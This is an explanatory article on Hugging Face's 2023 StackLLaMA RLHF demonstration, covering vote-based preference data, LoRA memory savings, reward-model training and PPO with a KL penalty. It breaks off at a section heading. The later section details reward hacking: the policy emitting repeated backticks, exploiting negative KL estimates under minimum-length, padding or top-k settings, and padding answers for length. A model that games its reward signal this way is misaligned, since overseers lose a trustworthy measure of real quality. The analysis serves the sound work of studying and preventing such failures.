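# StackLLaMA: Hugging Face's 2023 open demonstration of RLHF on LLaMA

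## What StackLLaMA was and why it was made

StackLLaMA is a language model that answers questions in the style of Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open machine-learning models and maintains software for training them, published it on 5 April 2023 with a tutorial on reproducing it. The team started with LLaMA-7B, the smallest in a family of language models that Meta had announced that February. They put it through every stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce answers that a model of human preferences scores highly. The description page for one of the released components, *Llama-se-rm-peft*, lists seven authors: Edward Beeching, Younes Belkada, Nathan Lambert, Nazneen Rajani, Kashif Rasul, Lewis Tunstall and Leandro von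 Werra.

The tutorial was a blog post, *StackLlama*, and its scripts went into TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), Hugging Face's open library for training language models after pretraining. Because of Meta's licence for LLaMA, Hugging Face released adapters for each of the three training stages instead of a complete model. Adapters are small files of added weights that users combine with their own copy of LLaMA. The adapter for the final model, *llama-7b-se-rl-peft*, takes up 33.6 MB. Anyone could try the finished model in a web demo. On the demo's Hugging Face discussion page, von Werra posted a request for a regular expression that detects email addresses and another for help with an alien in the backyard. Another user complained that the model could not work out 9 − 4.

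Hugging Face presented StackLLaMA as a demonstration that a language model could follow a target behaviour, in this case writing answers that Stack Exchange users would have rated more highly. It advised people to check the model's answers against other sources. An early draft of *Llama-se-rl-peft* (Beeching, Belkada and colleagues, 2023), the final model's description, also warned of weak results on questions that need highly specific or technical knowledge, even though much of the training data came from programmers. The blog post ended by advising that anyone with a real use in mind would still have to evaluate their model and compare it with others.

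### The three stages of RLHF

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. This makes it good at continuing text, which is a different skill from answering a question. Lambert's later textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from a much larger Meta model, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model outputs George W. Bush's name and then continues with text about the governor of Florida.

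Training a model to give good answers is hard because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert, Louis Castricato, von Werra and Alex Havrilla described this difficulty in *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, an introduction Hugging Face published in December 2022. They wrote that what makes a text good depends on the context and the reader, and that the usual automatic measures only compared a model's text with a reference text by simple rules. RLHF uses people's judgements instead. Their introduction counts pretraining as the first of its three steps. StackLLaMA started from a model that Meta had already pretrained, so its own three stages were supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning.

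Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training with the same objective as pretraining, but on the desired kind of text, in this case Stack Exchange questions followed by answers. After SFT, the model responds to a question with something that looks like an answer, but its training has included no information about which of several plausible answers people prefer.

The reward model is a language model altered to output a single number. It trains on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same question and a label for the one people preferred, until it tends to give the preferred answer the higher number. Comparisons give a cleaner signal than direct scores, which are hard to combine across people because their standards and values differ.

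A reward model can learn from judgements that people made beforehand and then score as many new answers as the training needs. Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL*, a version of the tutorial in the library's documentation, gives a practical reason for using one. If people rated the policy's answers during training, it would have to stop and wait for them after every round of optimisation, and it takes a great many rounds.

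In the last stage, the fine-tuned language model, called the policy in reinforcement learning, generates answers to a batch of questions, and the reward model scores them. Each score applies to a whole answer rather than to particular words. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm StackLLaMA used, therefore adjusts the probabilities of the word choices that led to the answer. It makes them somewhat more probable if the answer scored better than expected and somewhat less probable if it scored worse. The updated policy then answers a new batch of questions, and the cycle repeats. "Proximal" refers to the limit PPO places on each update, which matters because the scores for any one batch are noisy and a single large step in the wrong direction can wreck the model.

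PPO limits each step, but thousands of small steps can still carry the policy far from where it started. This is dangerous because the reward model only roughly imitates human judgement. Its scores are meaningful for texts that resemble its training data but may be wildly wrong for strange ones. A policy trained to raise its score will drift towards those errors if they produce higher scores. This is called reward hacking, and it means the measured reward goes up without the answers getting any better. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* describes extreme cases in which a model fills its text with exclamation marks or emojis, or generates patterns unrelated to natural language, and still gets a high reward.

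The standard protection is a second, frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, called the reference model. After the policy generates an answer, the reference model computes how probable it would have made each token. The further the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, the more is deducted from the reward. This deduction is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In *Lecture 10*, part of the course notes for his textbook, Lambert explains that the policy is penalized for putting probability where the reference model would not. An unusual answer can still earn a higher net reward, but only if its score outweighs the deduction. The penalty doesn't fix the reward model's flaws, but it reduces the reward the policy gets from drifting far enough to exploit them.

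### The field in spring 2023

RLHF was not new in April 2023. OpenAI had published the first code for RLHF on language models in 2019, and its ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, had made the method famous. But few organisations had used it at scale. The main systems in the December 2022 introduction came from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, which used language models of up to 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In May 2023 these three companies were still the main users of RLHF in industry, although many other groups had projects under way.

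Outsiders did have some software. At the end of 2022, Hugging Face listed three active open repositories: TRL, its expanded offshoot TRLX, and RL4LMs. TRL predated ChatGPT. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) dates the library's first commit to more than six years before March 2026 and describes its beginnings as a research codebase. The library's citation entry, von Werra, Belkada and colleagues' *TRL* (2020), includes six of StackLLaMA's seven authors, all but Rajani. Largely the same people therefore wrote the tool and the tutorial, and StackLLaMA also served to show what TRL could do. It was their second such demonstration in a month. The list of posts in the library's documentation, Hugging Face's *TRL*, has an entry for 9 March 2023 on applying RLHF to 20-billion-parameter models with a consumer graphics card.

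The open projects had lacked a strong model of manageable size to start from. *StackLlama* stresses this point, arguing that RLHF only adjusts how a model responds and that the ability has to be there already. LLaMA filled the gap. Meta AI's *Introducing LLaMA*, dated 24 February 2023, announced models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, with even the smallest trained on a trillion tokens. Meta's technical paper, *LLaMA* (2023), reports that the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks at a tenth of the size, and could run on a single GPU, the type of processor used to train language models.

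Meta AI licensed LLaMA only for non-commercial research and decided case by case who would get the weights. Academics, government and civil society organisations, and industry research laboratories were eligible. Hugging Face could build on LLaMA and publish what it had added, but readers who wanted to run the result had to apply to Meta for the base model first.

Researchers nonetheless rushed to fine-tune it. Wolfe, in *The History of Open-Source LLMs*, observes that much of this work was imitation, in which people trained LLaMA on the outputs of a stronger commercial model. The best-known case, Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023), appeared about three weeks before StackLLaMA. Researchers prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 with 175 human-written instructions and answers, generated 52,000 examples for less than $500, and fine-tuned LLaMA on them. Alpaca stopped after the first stage of RLHF.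 It used no preference pairs or reward model, and any human feedback that shaped its answers came indirectly, through OpenAI's model. StackLLaMA used answers written by people and went on to the two later stages, which open projects seldom attempted.

### Votes in place of raters, adapters in place of memory

To do so they had to find substitutes for two things that the big laboratories could buy. One was human preference labels. Usually, a language model generates several answers to each prompt and paid workers rank them. Hugging Face estimated in December 2022 that a reward model typically needed about 50,000 labelled samples, probably more than an academic laboratory could afford. The only large public dataset for general language models came from Anthropic, and the few others were smaller and covered particular tasks such as summarising.

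Stack Exchange offered something close to such labels for free. Its users had posted several answers to many questions, voted on them and marked some as accepted. Two answers to the same question with different scores form a preference pair. Hugging Face's *StackExchange Paired*, the dataset behind StackLLaMA, contains more than ten million entries, even with a limit of ten pairs per question.

Using Stack Exchange votes in place of paid ratings changed what "human feedback" meant. Paid raters compare a model's own outputs, following the laboratory's instructions. Stack Exchange voters had publicly judged answers written by other people, for their own reasons, and no one had asked them to compare two particular texts. The reward model was therefore trained on human writing but used to score text generated by a model. The voters were also unrepresentative of the public. Hugging Face pointed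 to a 2022 survey of Stack Overflow, which supplies a significant part of the data, in which most respondents described themselves as White or European men between 25 and 34. An answer that StackLLaMA's reward model scores highly is one that this community would probably have voted up, but it may not be correct or useful to other people.

Memory was also scarce. Hugging Face calculated the requirements for training a model with seven billion parameters. In the usual 16-bit format, each parameter takes two bytes, and the optimiser, which updates the parameters, needs about eight more. That comes to about 70 GB before training begins, and the intermediate results could push the total past the 80 GB of an A100, one of the largest GPUs in common use at the time. Reinforcement learning needs even more memory because it uses a policy, a reference model and a reward model. Even frozen, the latter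 two would add 14 GB each in the same format.

StackLLaMA avoided this problem by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Hugging Face's *PEFT Integration* lists LoRA among the methods that train a small number of extra parameters while the base model stays frozen. A LoRA adapter is a set of small added layers, usually attached to the parts of the network that relate tokens to one another. Training changes only the adapter, so the optimiser has to store very little data. Because the original weights don't change, they can be kept in memory at lower precision, using one byte per parameter, or 7 GB for LLaMA-7B. Hugging Face's rule of thumb for the complete setup was 1.2 to 1.4 GB per billion parameters, or less than 10 GB for a model of this size.

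Adapters also saved memory in the reinforcement learning stage. The policy was the frozen fine-tuned model plus an adapter, and the reference model was the same frozen model without it, so both could share one copy in memory. Adapters suited Meta's licence too, since Hugging Face could release a 33.6 MB adapter without releasing LLaMA.

Reducing memory use did not make the training quick or easy. The tutorial's sample command uses eight GPUs in one machine, and *StackLLaMA* describes the demo model as the result of many experiments and failed runs. A team that follows the finished recipe avoids much of this trial and error, but the memory figures don't include the effort it took Hugging Face.

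## The training recipe, step by step

### From votes to preference pairs

To build preference pairs from Stack Exchange's votes and accepted answers, the StackLLaMA team needed a single number for each answer. Hugging Face took its rule from Askell, Bai and colleagues' *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), a paper from Anthropic:

score = log₂(1 + votes), rounded to the nearest integer, plus 1 if the questioner accepted the answer

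Answers with a negative total score −1. "Votes" here has to mean upvotes minus downvotes, since a plain count of upvotes could never be negative. An answer that nobody has voted on scores 0, because log₂(1) is 0 and the −1 applies only below zero. For answers that the questioner did not accept, the rule works out as follows:

| Votes | Score |
|---|---|
| below 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 |
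| 5 to 10 | 3 |
| 11 to 21 | 4 |
| 22 to 44 | 5 |
| 45 to 89 | 6 |

Suppose a question has an accepted answer with 6 votes and another answer with 30. The accepted answer scores 4, because log₂(7) is 2.81, which rounds to 3, and acceptance adds 1, about as much as doubling the votes would. The other answer scores 5, since log₂(31) is 4.95, so it becomes the preferred one even though the asker chose the answer with 6 votes.

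The later training uses only the order of the two answers, and taking a logarithm never changes which vote total is larger, so the formula matters only because of the acceptance bonus and the rounding. The rounding has odd effects near the cutoffs between scores. Two unaccepted answers with 21 and 22 votes score 4 and 5, so they can form a pair. Two with 22 and 44 votes both score 5, so they can't, even though one has twice as many votes.

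Votes also depend on how long an answer has been on the site. In SHP, a dataset of 385,000 preferences from Reddit, a comment counts as preferred only if it has the higher score and was posted later than the other comment, according to a copy of the dataset's description on DagsHub. An earlier comment's higher score might only reflect its extra time on the site. The Stack Exchange rule has no such condition, so some of its pairs may favour an answer because it was posted earlier.

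Askell and colleagues had used the rule to produce one pair per question, 5.8 million in all. They trained preference models first on these pairs and then on other comparisons, such as human judgements of summaries. In StackLLaMA, the votes were the only source of preferences.

Hugging Face also drew more pairs from each question, up to a limit of ten so that long threads wouldn't dominate the data. Five answers with different scores give ten possible pairs, and twelve give 66. The team converted the web pages' HTML to Markdown, a plain-text format that puts three backticks before and after a block of code, and shuffled the pairs. The published dataset, *stack-exchange-paired*, has separate portions for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its file listing shows the reinforcement learning portion as 20 files of about 314 MB each, or 6.3 GB in total.

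### Fitting the model into memory

Hugging Face calculated that ordinary training would take 70 GB, counting the parameters and the two running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps for each one. This figure leaves out the gradients, which give the direction and size of each parameter's next change. At two bytes each, they would add 14 GB, for a total of 84 GB before counting any intermediate results, which is more than an 80 GB A100 can hold.

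The 8-bit format that brings the weights down to 7 GB also rounds them coarsely. Such numbers are a poor basis for ordinary training, which depends on very small changes, but LoRA never changes them. To each frozen weight matrix W it adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. For an input x, the layer then computes

Wx + (α/r)BAx

The rank r is the width of the thin matrices, and α controls how strongly the adapter affects the output. For supervised fine-tuning, the team set r to 16 and α to 32, so the adapter's contribution is multiplied by 2. An attention matrix in LLaMA-7B has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. Its adapter has two matrices with 4,096 × 16 weights each, about 131,000 in total, which is less than 1% of the original.

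The size of the released fine-tuning adapter is consistent with this arithmetic. Its Hugging Face repository, *llama-7b-se-peft*, holds 33.6 MB of 32-bit numbers, or 8.4 million weights at four bytes each. That matches two adapted matrices in each of LLaMA-7B's 32 layers. Training therefore adjusted about one weight for every 800 in the full model. Adam needs eight bytes per trained weight, which comes to 67 MB, compared with 56 GB for training every weight.

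Most of the remaining memory holds the frozen weights and the intermediate results, and the latter grow with batch size and text length. Using the same rule of thumb that gave an estimate of under 10 GB for LLaMA-7B, Hugging Face estimated that one 80 GB A100 could fine-tune a model with 50 to 60 billion parameters.

A later experiment suggests that training so few weights need not make the model worse. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) describes adding LoRA to the PPO stage of another LLaMA recipe. The results were slightly better than the original's, and training needed two A100s instead of eight. In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce and colleagues (2023) also used LoRA for PPO, but they left out a comparison with full training because of its "extreme cost".

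### Supervised fine-tuning

The first stage was ordinary next-token prediction on a subset of the Stack Exchange data. Each text had one label before the question and another before the answer. The team kept this format through all three stages, so the reward model only scored answers in the format it was trained on.

The team used packing to prepare the training batches. They joined many texts end to end, with a special token between them, and cut the stream into blocks as long as the model's context, so every position held a token that the model could learn from. The usual method is to pad the shorter texts in a batch with blank tokens to match the longest, because a GPU processes a batch as a rectangular block. If a batch contains texts of 300, 500 and 700 tokens, 600 of the 2,100 positions are padding and contribute nothing.

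Packing splits some answers across two blocks, so the second part begins without its question. The team had over ten million examples and could tolerate this, but it suggested a conventional data loader for people with little data who worry about losing the ends of texts. Since the model learns from every token in a packed block, it is also trained to generate questions.

After a few thousand steps, the team merged the adapter into the model by adding its scaled product BA to W. The result was a normal model of the original size, which could serve as the frozen base for the next adapter. To rebuild StackLLaMA from the released adapters, a user therefore has to obtain LLaMA-7B, merge in the fine-tuning adapter and then add the one from reinforcement learning.

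### The reward model

The reward model also started from the fine-tuned LLaMA. During training it scores both answers in a pair. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −ln σ(r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ is the score of the answer that voters preferred and r₂ is the score of the other. The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. One can read its value here as the probability that the model assigns to the voters' ordering.

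Suppose the reward model scores the preferred answer 1.2 and the other 0.4. The difference is 0.8, σ(0.8) is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were reversed, the difference would be −0.8 and the loss 1.17. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. Training therefore corrects the model more when it ranks the answers in the wrong order, and less as the preferred answer's lead grows.

The loss does not depend on the size of the gap in votes, so it has the same form for a pair with vote scores of 5 and 4 as for a pair with scores of 9 and −1. It depends only on the difference between the reward model's two outputs, so adding 100 to every output would not change the loss. A reward of 2 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other rewards from the same model.

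The team trained on 100,000 pairs, about 1% of those available, for a single pass with a batch size of 4. The adapter had a rank of 8, smaller than in the first stage. Training took a few hours on eight A100s. On 50,000 held-out pairs, the model gave the higher score to the voters' choice 67% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Hugging Face acknowledged that 67% sounds low but argued that the task is very hard even for human annotators. The way the team built the pairs supports this, since no reader could reliably tell an answer with 22 votes from one with 21. But 67% is an average over all pairs, and Hugging Face did not break it down by the gap in votes. The model may have done well on clear cases and guessed on near-ties, or it may have made many mistakes on both. The first would be much less worrying in a model whose scores would guide training.

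The 67% also applies only to human writing, and the answers in the next stage are machine-written. Askell and colleagues had found signs that this difference matters, and suspected that preference models trained on both human and machine text had a particular advantage on later tasks involving machine text.

The researchers also found that a warm-up on Stack Exchange answers or similar material was typically worse than none for learning new tasks when the loss trained models only to rank answers. It helped consistently when the loss also trained them to predict the text of the better answer. They hypothesised that ranking alone teaches trivial features, such as length or how often certain tokens appear. StackLLaMA's reward model had been trained to predict Stack Exchange text in the previous stage, but its own training used ranking alone. If the hypothesis is right, the reward model could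 have reached 67% partly by relying on superficial features that tend to accompany good answers.

### The reinforcement learning loop

In each round of the final stage, the code subtracts a fixed baseline from the reward model's scores before PPO updates the policy. Because the scale of the scores is arbitrary, the baseline sets a zero point, so a positive reward can mean that an answer is better than some chosen standard. Santacroce and colleagues describe a similar step, which sets the average reward of the fine-tuned model's answers to zero and makes PPO more stable.

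The reward that PPO tries to increase also includes the KL penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β KL(x, y)

Here x is the question, y is the answer, r is the reward model's score and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. TRL estimates the KL term from the policy's sampled answer, as the logarithm of the policy's probability for that answer divided by the reference model's probability for it.

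Suppose β is 0.2 and the policy writes an answer that scores 2.0, but assigns it 20 times the probability that the reference model does. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is 0.6 and the net reward is 1.4. A second answer scores 2.5, but the policy is 3,000 times as likely as the reference model to write it. The logarithm is about 8, so the penalty is 1.6 and the net reward is 0.9. PPO would favour the first answer despite its lower score. If β were 0.05, the penalties would be 0.15 and 0.4, and the second answer would have the higher net reward. β therefore controls how far the policy can move from the reference model to gain a higher score.

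Calculating the penalty requires probabilities from both the policy and the reference model for every answer. Because the two models share one frozen base, the program can get the reference model's probabilities by switching off the policy's adapter. Sharing the base saves 7 GB in 8-bit format.

The team trained for 20 hours on 24 A100s using data parallelism, in which each GPU held its own copy of the setup and worked on different questions. The average reward stopped rising after around 1,000 steps. Hugging Face reported that about 20 hours on eight A100s, a third of the computing, gave decent results. It also wrote that anyone could run the example on a single GPU, which is mainly a claim about memory, since even the shorter run would take one A100 about a week.

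### The missing evaluation

Hugging Face published its scripts, data and training logs, so outsiders with access to LLaMA could inspect or repeat every stage. It published far less about the finished model's quality. The tutorial shows a rising reward curve and a screenshot of one answer. Its authors thought the answer looked coherent and noted that it included a Google link, but they joked that readers shouldn't yet trust the model on "LLaMA matters".

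The tutorial doesn't compare the final model with the fine-tuned model from the first stage, so readers can't tell from the release whether reinforcement learning improved the answers. The reward curve can't show this either, because PPO trained the policy to raise the reward. Hugging Face did suggest a suitable test in its advice to readers, which was to rank answers from different versions of a model, much as the reward dataset ranks answers from different people.

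AlpacaFarm also took LLaMA through the three stages. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* reports that AlpacaFarm's fine-tuned model had a win rate of 37% against OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and that the win rate rose to 47% after PPO. PPO can therefore make a LLaMA model noticeably better. But AlpacaFarm trained its reward model on human raters' comparisons of model-written answers, so the gain is weak evidence about StackLLaMA's reward model, which was trained on votes for human-written answers.

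In the final model's description, Beeching and colleagues warn that StackLLaMA may give incorrect or misleading answers and may produce hateful or offensive language, and they link to an example that a user reported. They rule out using it to replace human expertise. An earlier draft attributed wrong answers to the inherent limits of LLaMA's architecture. The recipe also contributes to wrong answers because no stage checks whether an answer is true, so a confident mistake that resembles a popular answer can earn a high reward.

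Beeching and colleagues also warn that the model may copy answers word for word from its training data, and they call for research into tracing its output to the source. Stack Exchange contributors publish under a Creative Commons licence that requires crediting the author. StackLLaMA doesn't name its sources, so readers can't easily tell whether an answer is copied or whom to credit.

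## Reward hacking: what the authors saw and what experiments found

### The repeated backticks

In some of StackLLaMA's training runs, the reward suddenly jumped. The team read the answers behind these jumps and found mostly repeated triple backticks, which mark a block of code. *StackLlama* traces this to the reward model, which had learned that Stack Exchange answers containing code usually rank higher than those without it.

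The pattern is sensible to learn from a dataset full of programming questions, since working code often makes an answer more useful. But the reward model rewarded the backticks around code even when there was nothing useful between them. People rarely post pages of backticks, so the training data had few examples from which the model could learn that such pages are worthless.

Anyone watching only the reward curve would have mistaken the jump for progress. Hugging Face advises TRL users to read their model's output, because some faults that barely show in the metrics are obvious in the text.

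The team wrote that they saw the problem "fairly rarely" and that the KL penalty should generally counteract it. They didn't say how many runs it affected, or how many of the failed runs before the demo model involved reward hacking. The report is therefore good evidence that the exploit happens but weak evidence of how often. It also covers only an obvious hack. A policy that padded its answers with unnecessary code or text would still produce output that looked normal.

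### When the KL penalty becomes a bonus

The KL penalty can become a source of unearned reward because TRL's estimate of the KL divergence can be negative. The true divergence is never negative, but calculating it exactly would mean considering every answer the policy might write. TRL instead sums the log ratios of the tokens in the sampled answer, and a token's log ratio is negative whenever the policy gives that token a lower probability than the reference model does.

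This is normally harmless, because a policy seldom generates tokens to which it assigns low probability. Suppose an answer can only stop or continue with one particular word. The policy gives stopping a probability of 0.9 and continuing 0.1, while the reference model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. If the answer stops, the estimate is ln(0.9/0.6), or 0.41. If it continues, the estimate is ln(0.1/0.4), or −1.39. Since the policy stops nine times out of ten, the average is about 0.23, which is positive, as it should be.

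If the program enforces a minimum length that the answer hasn't reached, it blocks the special token that ends an answer, so the answer continues every time and the estimate is always −1.39. With β at 0.2, subtracting this negative penalty adds 0.28 to the reward. Twenty such forced tokens would add about 5.5. The bonus grows as the policy's probability for the forced token shrinks, and at a probability of 0.01 it would be 0.74 per token.

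Two other generation settings can cause the same problem:

- **Padding:** A program that generates several answers together pads the finished ones until the longest is done. Unless it excludes the padding from the calculation, the policy can gain reward by giving those tokens very low probabilities.
- **Top-k sampling:** This restricts the choice to the k most probable tokens. A policy that spreads its probability over many tokens can give each of the top k less than the reference model does, yet the program still has to choose one of them.

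Hugging Face's explanation of the minimum-length case has two versions. In the older one, which a forum user quotes in *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, the policy assigns high probability to the end token and low probability to everything else, as in the example above. A later copy reverses these probabilities, which would make the KL estimate positive rather than negative.

Hugging Face warns that exploiting such a bug can be much easier for a model than learning to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A large negative KL estimate can also outweigh the real reward. Hugging Face therefore recommends sampling from the policy's full probability distribution, with no minimum length and no top-k limit, and keeping the measured KL between 0 and 10. StackLLaMA's training loop generated answers in batches and used the same kind of estimate, so it also depended on correct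 settings.

In another forum thread, *Unstable PPO training*, a user posted a log in which TRL reported a KL divergence of −5,529.82 and warned that this could be "a precursor for failed training". With β at 0.2, that figure would add more than 1,100 to the reward. The program then crashed because its statistics no longer contained valid numbers. The user had tried several remedies, including a minimum answer length, which can itself cause negative KL estimates.

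Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found further errors in how training programs use KL estimates. A program can include the estimate in the reward as an ordinary number, as StackLLaMA did, or treat it as a separate loss and calculate directly how changing the model's weights would change it. They argue that developers using the second design, in methods such as GRPO (a relative of PPO), may have chosen formulas because they estimate the KL value well, which doesn't guarantee that the formulas push the policy in the right direction.

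*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* shows that if a program uses the simple log ratio as a loss, the resulting gradient averages to zero. In the example above, raising the probability of continuing from 0.100 to 0.101 increases that token's log ratio by about 0.01, and the policy generates it one time in ten. The log ratio for stopping falls by about 0.0011, and the policy stops nine times in ten. These effects cancel on average, so the supposed penalty contributes only noise.

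A more elaborate formula adds the reference model's probability divided by the policy's, minus 1. Used as a loss, it reduces the KL divergence in the wrong direction. It penalises the policy for leaving out text that the reference model would write, instead of the intended penalty for writing text that the reference model would not. Another common shortcut adds up the divergence token by token and ignores how each token affects later ones. StackLLaMA avoided the errors that come from using the estimate as a loss because its penalty was part of the reward, but a developer who moved the penalty into the loss could introduce them.

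### How much of the improvement was length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied a less conspicuous way to raise the reward, writing longer answers. One of its three test settings closely followed StackLLaMA. The researchers used TRL, LLaMA-7B, LoRA adapters and 100,000 Stack Exchange pairs, and started PPO from TRL's publicly available fine-tuned model. Their runs were smaller, with 150 to 200 training steps on two GPUs. They allowed answers of up to 256 tokens, twice the limit in the TRL code they adapted.

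Their reward model agreed with the voters on 70% of test pairs, close to the 67% that Hugging Face reported. A rule that always picked the longer answer agreed on 59.6%. Guessing would give 50%, so length alone achieved almost half of the reward model's advantage over chance. When the policy wrote eight answers to the same question, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.55, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

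The researchers also tracked the gap between the reward model's two scores for each training pair. For most pairs the gap stayed close to zero, so the model was nearly guessing. When it was confident, it tended to favour the longer answer, and this caused most of its confident mistakes. Hugging Face's 67% accuracy therefore probably combines many near-guesses with fewer confident judgements that rely on length. It is unclear whether the near-guesses were also the pairs with the closest votes.

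PPO increased the average answer from 203 to 257 tokens. That is right at the limit, so almost every answer must have continued until the program cut it off. To find out what the extra length was worth, Singhal and colleagues ran PPO again without the reward model. They replaced its score with

reward = 1 − |length/250 − 1|

An answer of 250 tokens earns a reward of 1, and answers of 200 or 300 tokens earn 0.8, regardless of content. As a simpler comparison, the researchers generated eight answers from the fine-tuned model and kept the longest. They used 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models to judge 500 answers from each version against the fine-tuned model's ordinary answers.

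| Version | Average length in tokens | Win rate against the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 257 | 58% |
| PPO rewarded only for length | 252 | 59% |
| Longest of eight answers | 249 | 57% |

With 500 comparisons, each win rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so these three results are effectively the same. The reward model and all the training that used it did no better with these judges than picking the longest of eight answers.

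Besides writing longer answers, the policy learned something else that the reward model scored highly, but it didn't give PPO a measurable advantage over the length-only version. Singhal and colleagues grouped answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared rewards within each band. About 53% of the reward increase on Stack Exchange remained after this adjustment, compared with 2% in WebGPT, a dataset of human judgements about answers to general questions. They cautioned that the fine-tuned Stack Exchange model already wrote answers near the length limit, which left little room to gain reward through length.

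One published example suggests what that might look like. A user asks how to detect an unplugged power cord on Symbian, an old phone operating system. The fine-tuned model replies with a numbered list of links. After PPO, the reply has bold text, a friendly tone and a block of code, but it describes Android instead, and the code deals with the time. It looks much more like a popular Stack Exchange answer but still doesn't solve the problem.

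The judges could have been favouring long answers too, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledged that this kind of evaluation may have a length bias. But another of their experiments shows that length didn't fully determine the judges' choices. They removed training pairs until the preferred answer was longer as often as it was shorter, by similar amounts. The new reward model matched voters' preferences on just 61.9% of pairs, but the correlation between length and reward almost disappeared. After PPO with this model, answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before reinforcement learning, and the judges preferred them to answers from standard PPO 57% of the time.

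So a reward model that was less accurate on the test pairs produced a better policy. Part of the original model's accuracy came from a pattern that predicted votes but was easy to exploit. For the same reason, raising the accuracy of StackLLaMA's reward model above 67% would not necessarily have meant better answers after PPO.

The researchers also added pairs in which an answer to the question was preferred to one taken from a different question, which trained the reward model to favor relevant answers. The reward model's accuracy rose to 72.6%, and the resulting policy won 58% of comparisons with standard PPO while writing answers just as long.

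Changes to PPO itself worked less well. Tripling the strength of the KL penalty only reduced the average length from 257 to 250 tokens, and the answers lost to standard PPO's more often than they won. On Stack Exchange, training failed when the researchers penalized length in the reward or left long answers out of the updates. With direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, answers still grew to 248 tokens.

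The KL result is a reason to rely less on Hugging Face's expectation that the penalty would counteract exploits. A strong penalty should discourage a page of backticks, which is very different from anything the reference model would normally write. It has much less effect on long answers, because the policy can keep adding ordinary sentences without moving very far from the reference model.

### A replication that made the answers worse

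Santacroce and colleagues also re-created StackLLaMA's experiment while testing ways to save memory, and they got a less favourable result. They used 150,000 samples and paired only the best answer to each question with up to three others, partly because the top-voted answers were longer on average, which they said led to "trivial reward models". Of their four datasets, they found Stack Exchange the most difficult because its questions were diverse and specific.

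During PPO, their models often learned to repeat their answers. Several attempts to fix this failed in the standard version, which trained LoRA adapters much as StackLLaMA did. With GPT-4 as the judge, the fine-tuned model won 46.4% of its comparisons with this PPO model, lost 42.0%, and tied the rest. Reinforcement learning had apparently made the answers slightly worse, but if GPT-4 judged 500 questions, the 4.4-point gap would be only about one standard error.

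The way they chose the final models may have contributed. They kept the version with the highest average reward from each run, excluding obvious breakdowns. This works when the reward tracks quality, but if a policy is exploiting the reward model, the version with the highest reward may be the one that exploits it most.

A variant called Hydra-PPO didn't develop the repetition. It uses one model with two outputs, one for predicting the next token and another for scoring answers. Supervised training teaches it both tasks together. PPO then adds one adapter for the policy and another for the critic, which predicts how much reward an answer will receive. Hydra-PPO beat the ordinary fine-tuned model by 48.6% to 42.4%, and standard PPO by 51.8% to 36.8%.

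Santacroce and colleagues suggest that Hydra-PPO may have done better because its reward model was better. But Hydra-PPO barely beat the combined model it started reinforcement learning from, by 45.6% to 45.2%. On this dataset, it avoided the damage that standard PPO caused but showed no clear benefit from reinforcement learning. A version that shared one adapter between the policy and the critic did much worse, losing to the fine-tuned model by 51.8% to 35.0%.

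The problem also seems to depend on the data. On Reddit summaries, the same standard PPO beat the fine-tuned model by 44.8% to 31.6%. LoRA and PPO could therefore improve a LLaMA model, but were less dependable with rewards learned from Stack Exchange votes.

Singhal and colleagues found that standard PPO won 58% of comparisons with the fine-tuned model, while Santacroce and colleagues found that it lost slightly more often than it won. The results could differ because the two groups built their pairs differently, trained their own reward models and used different strengths of KL penalty. Singhal and colleagues also generated their test answers with a repetition penalty, which makes tokens already in the text less likely to appear again and could have hidden the fault that Santacroce and colleagues saw.

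Both groups used language models as judges, and neither tested whether the answers were correct. A judge that favors long, confident and well-formatted text could reward some of the same features as the reward model. Human experts checking the code and the facts might have ranked the models differently. The findings the two studies share are more informative than either win rate. Both found that length was an easy shortcut for a reward model trained on Stack Exchange votes, and that PPO could raise the reward without reliably improving the answers.

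Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats over-optimisation as a continuing risk of training on a stand-in for what users want, although developers now also use rewards that a program can verify. Individual findings can depend heavily on the set-up. In 2026, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* showed that one reported case of reward hacking disappeared with a newer Llama model and minor fixes, and that also correcting two bugs reversed the original result.

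## How the recipe was received, reused and replaced

### Rival projects and the word "first"

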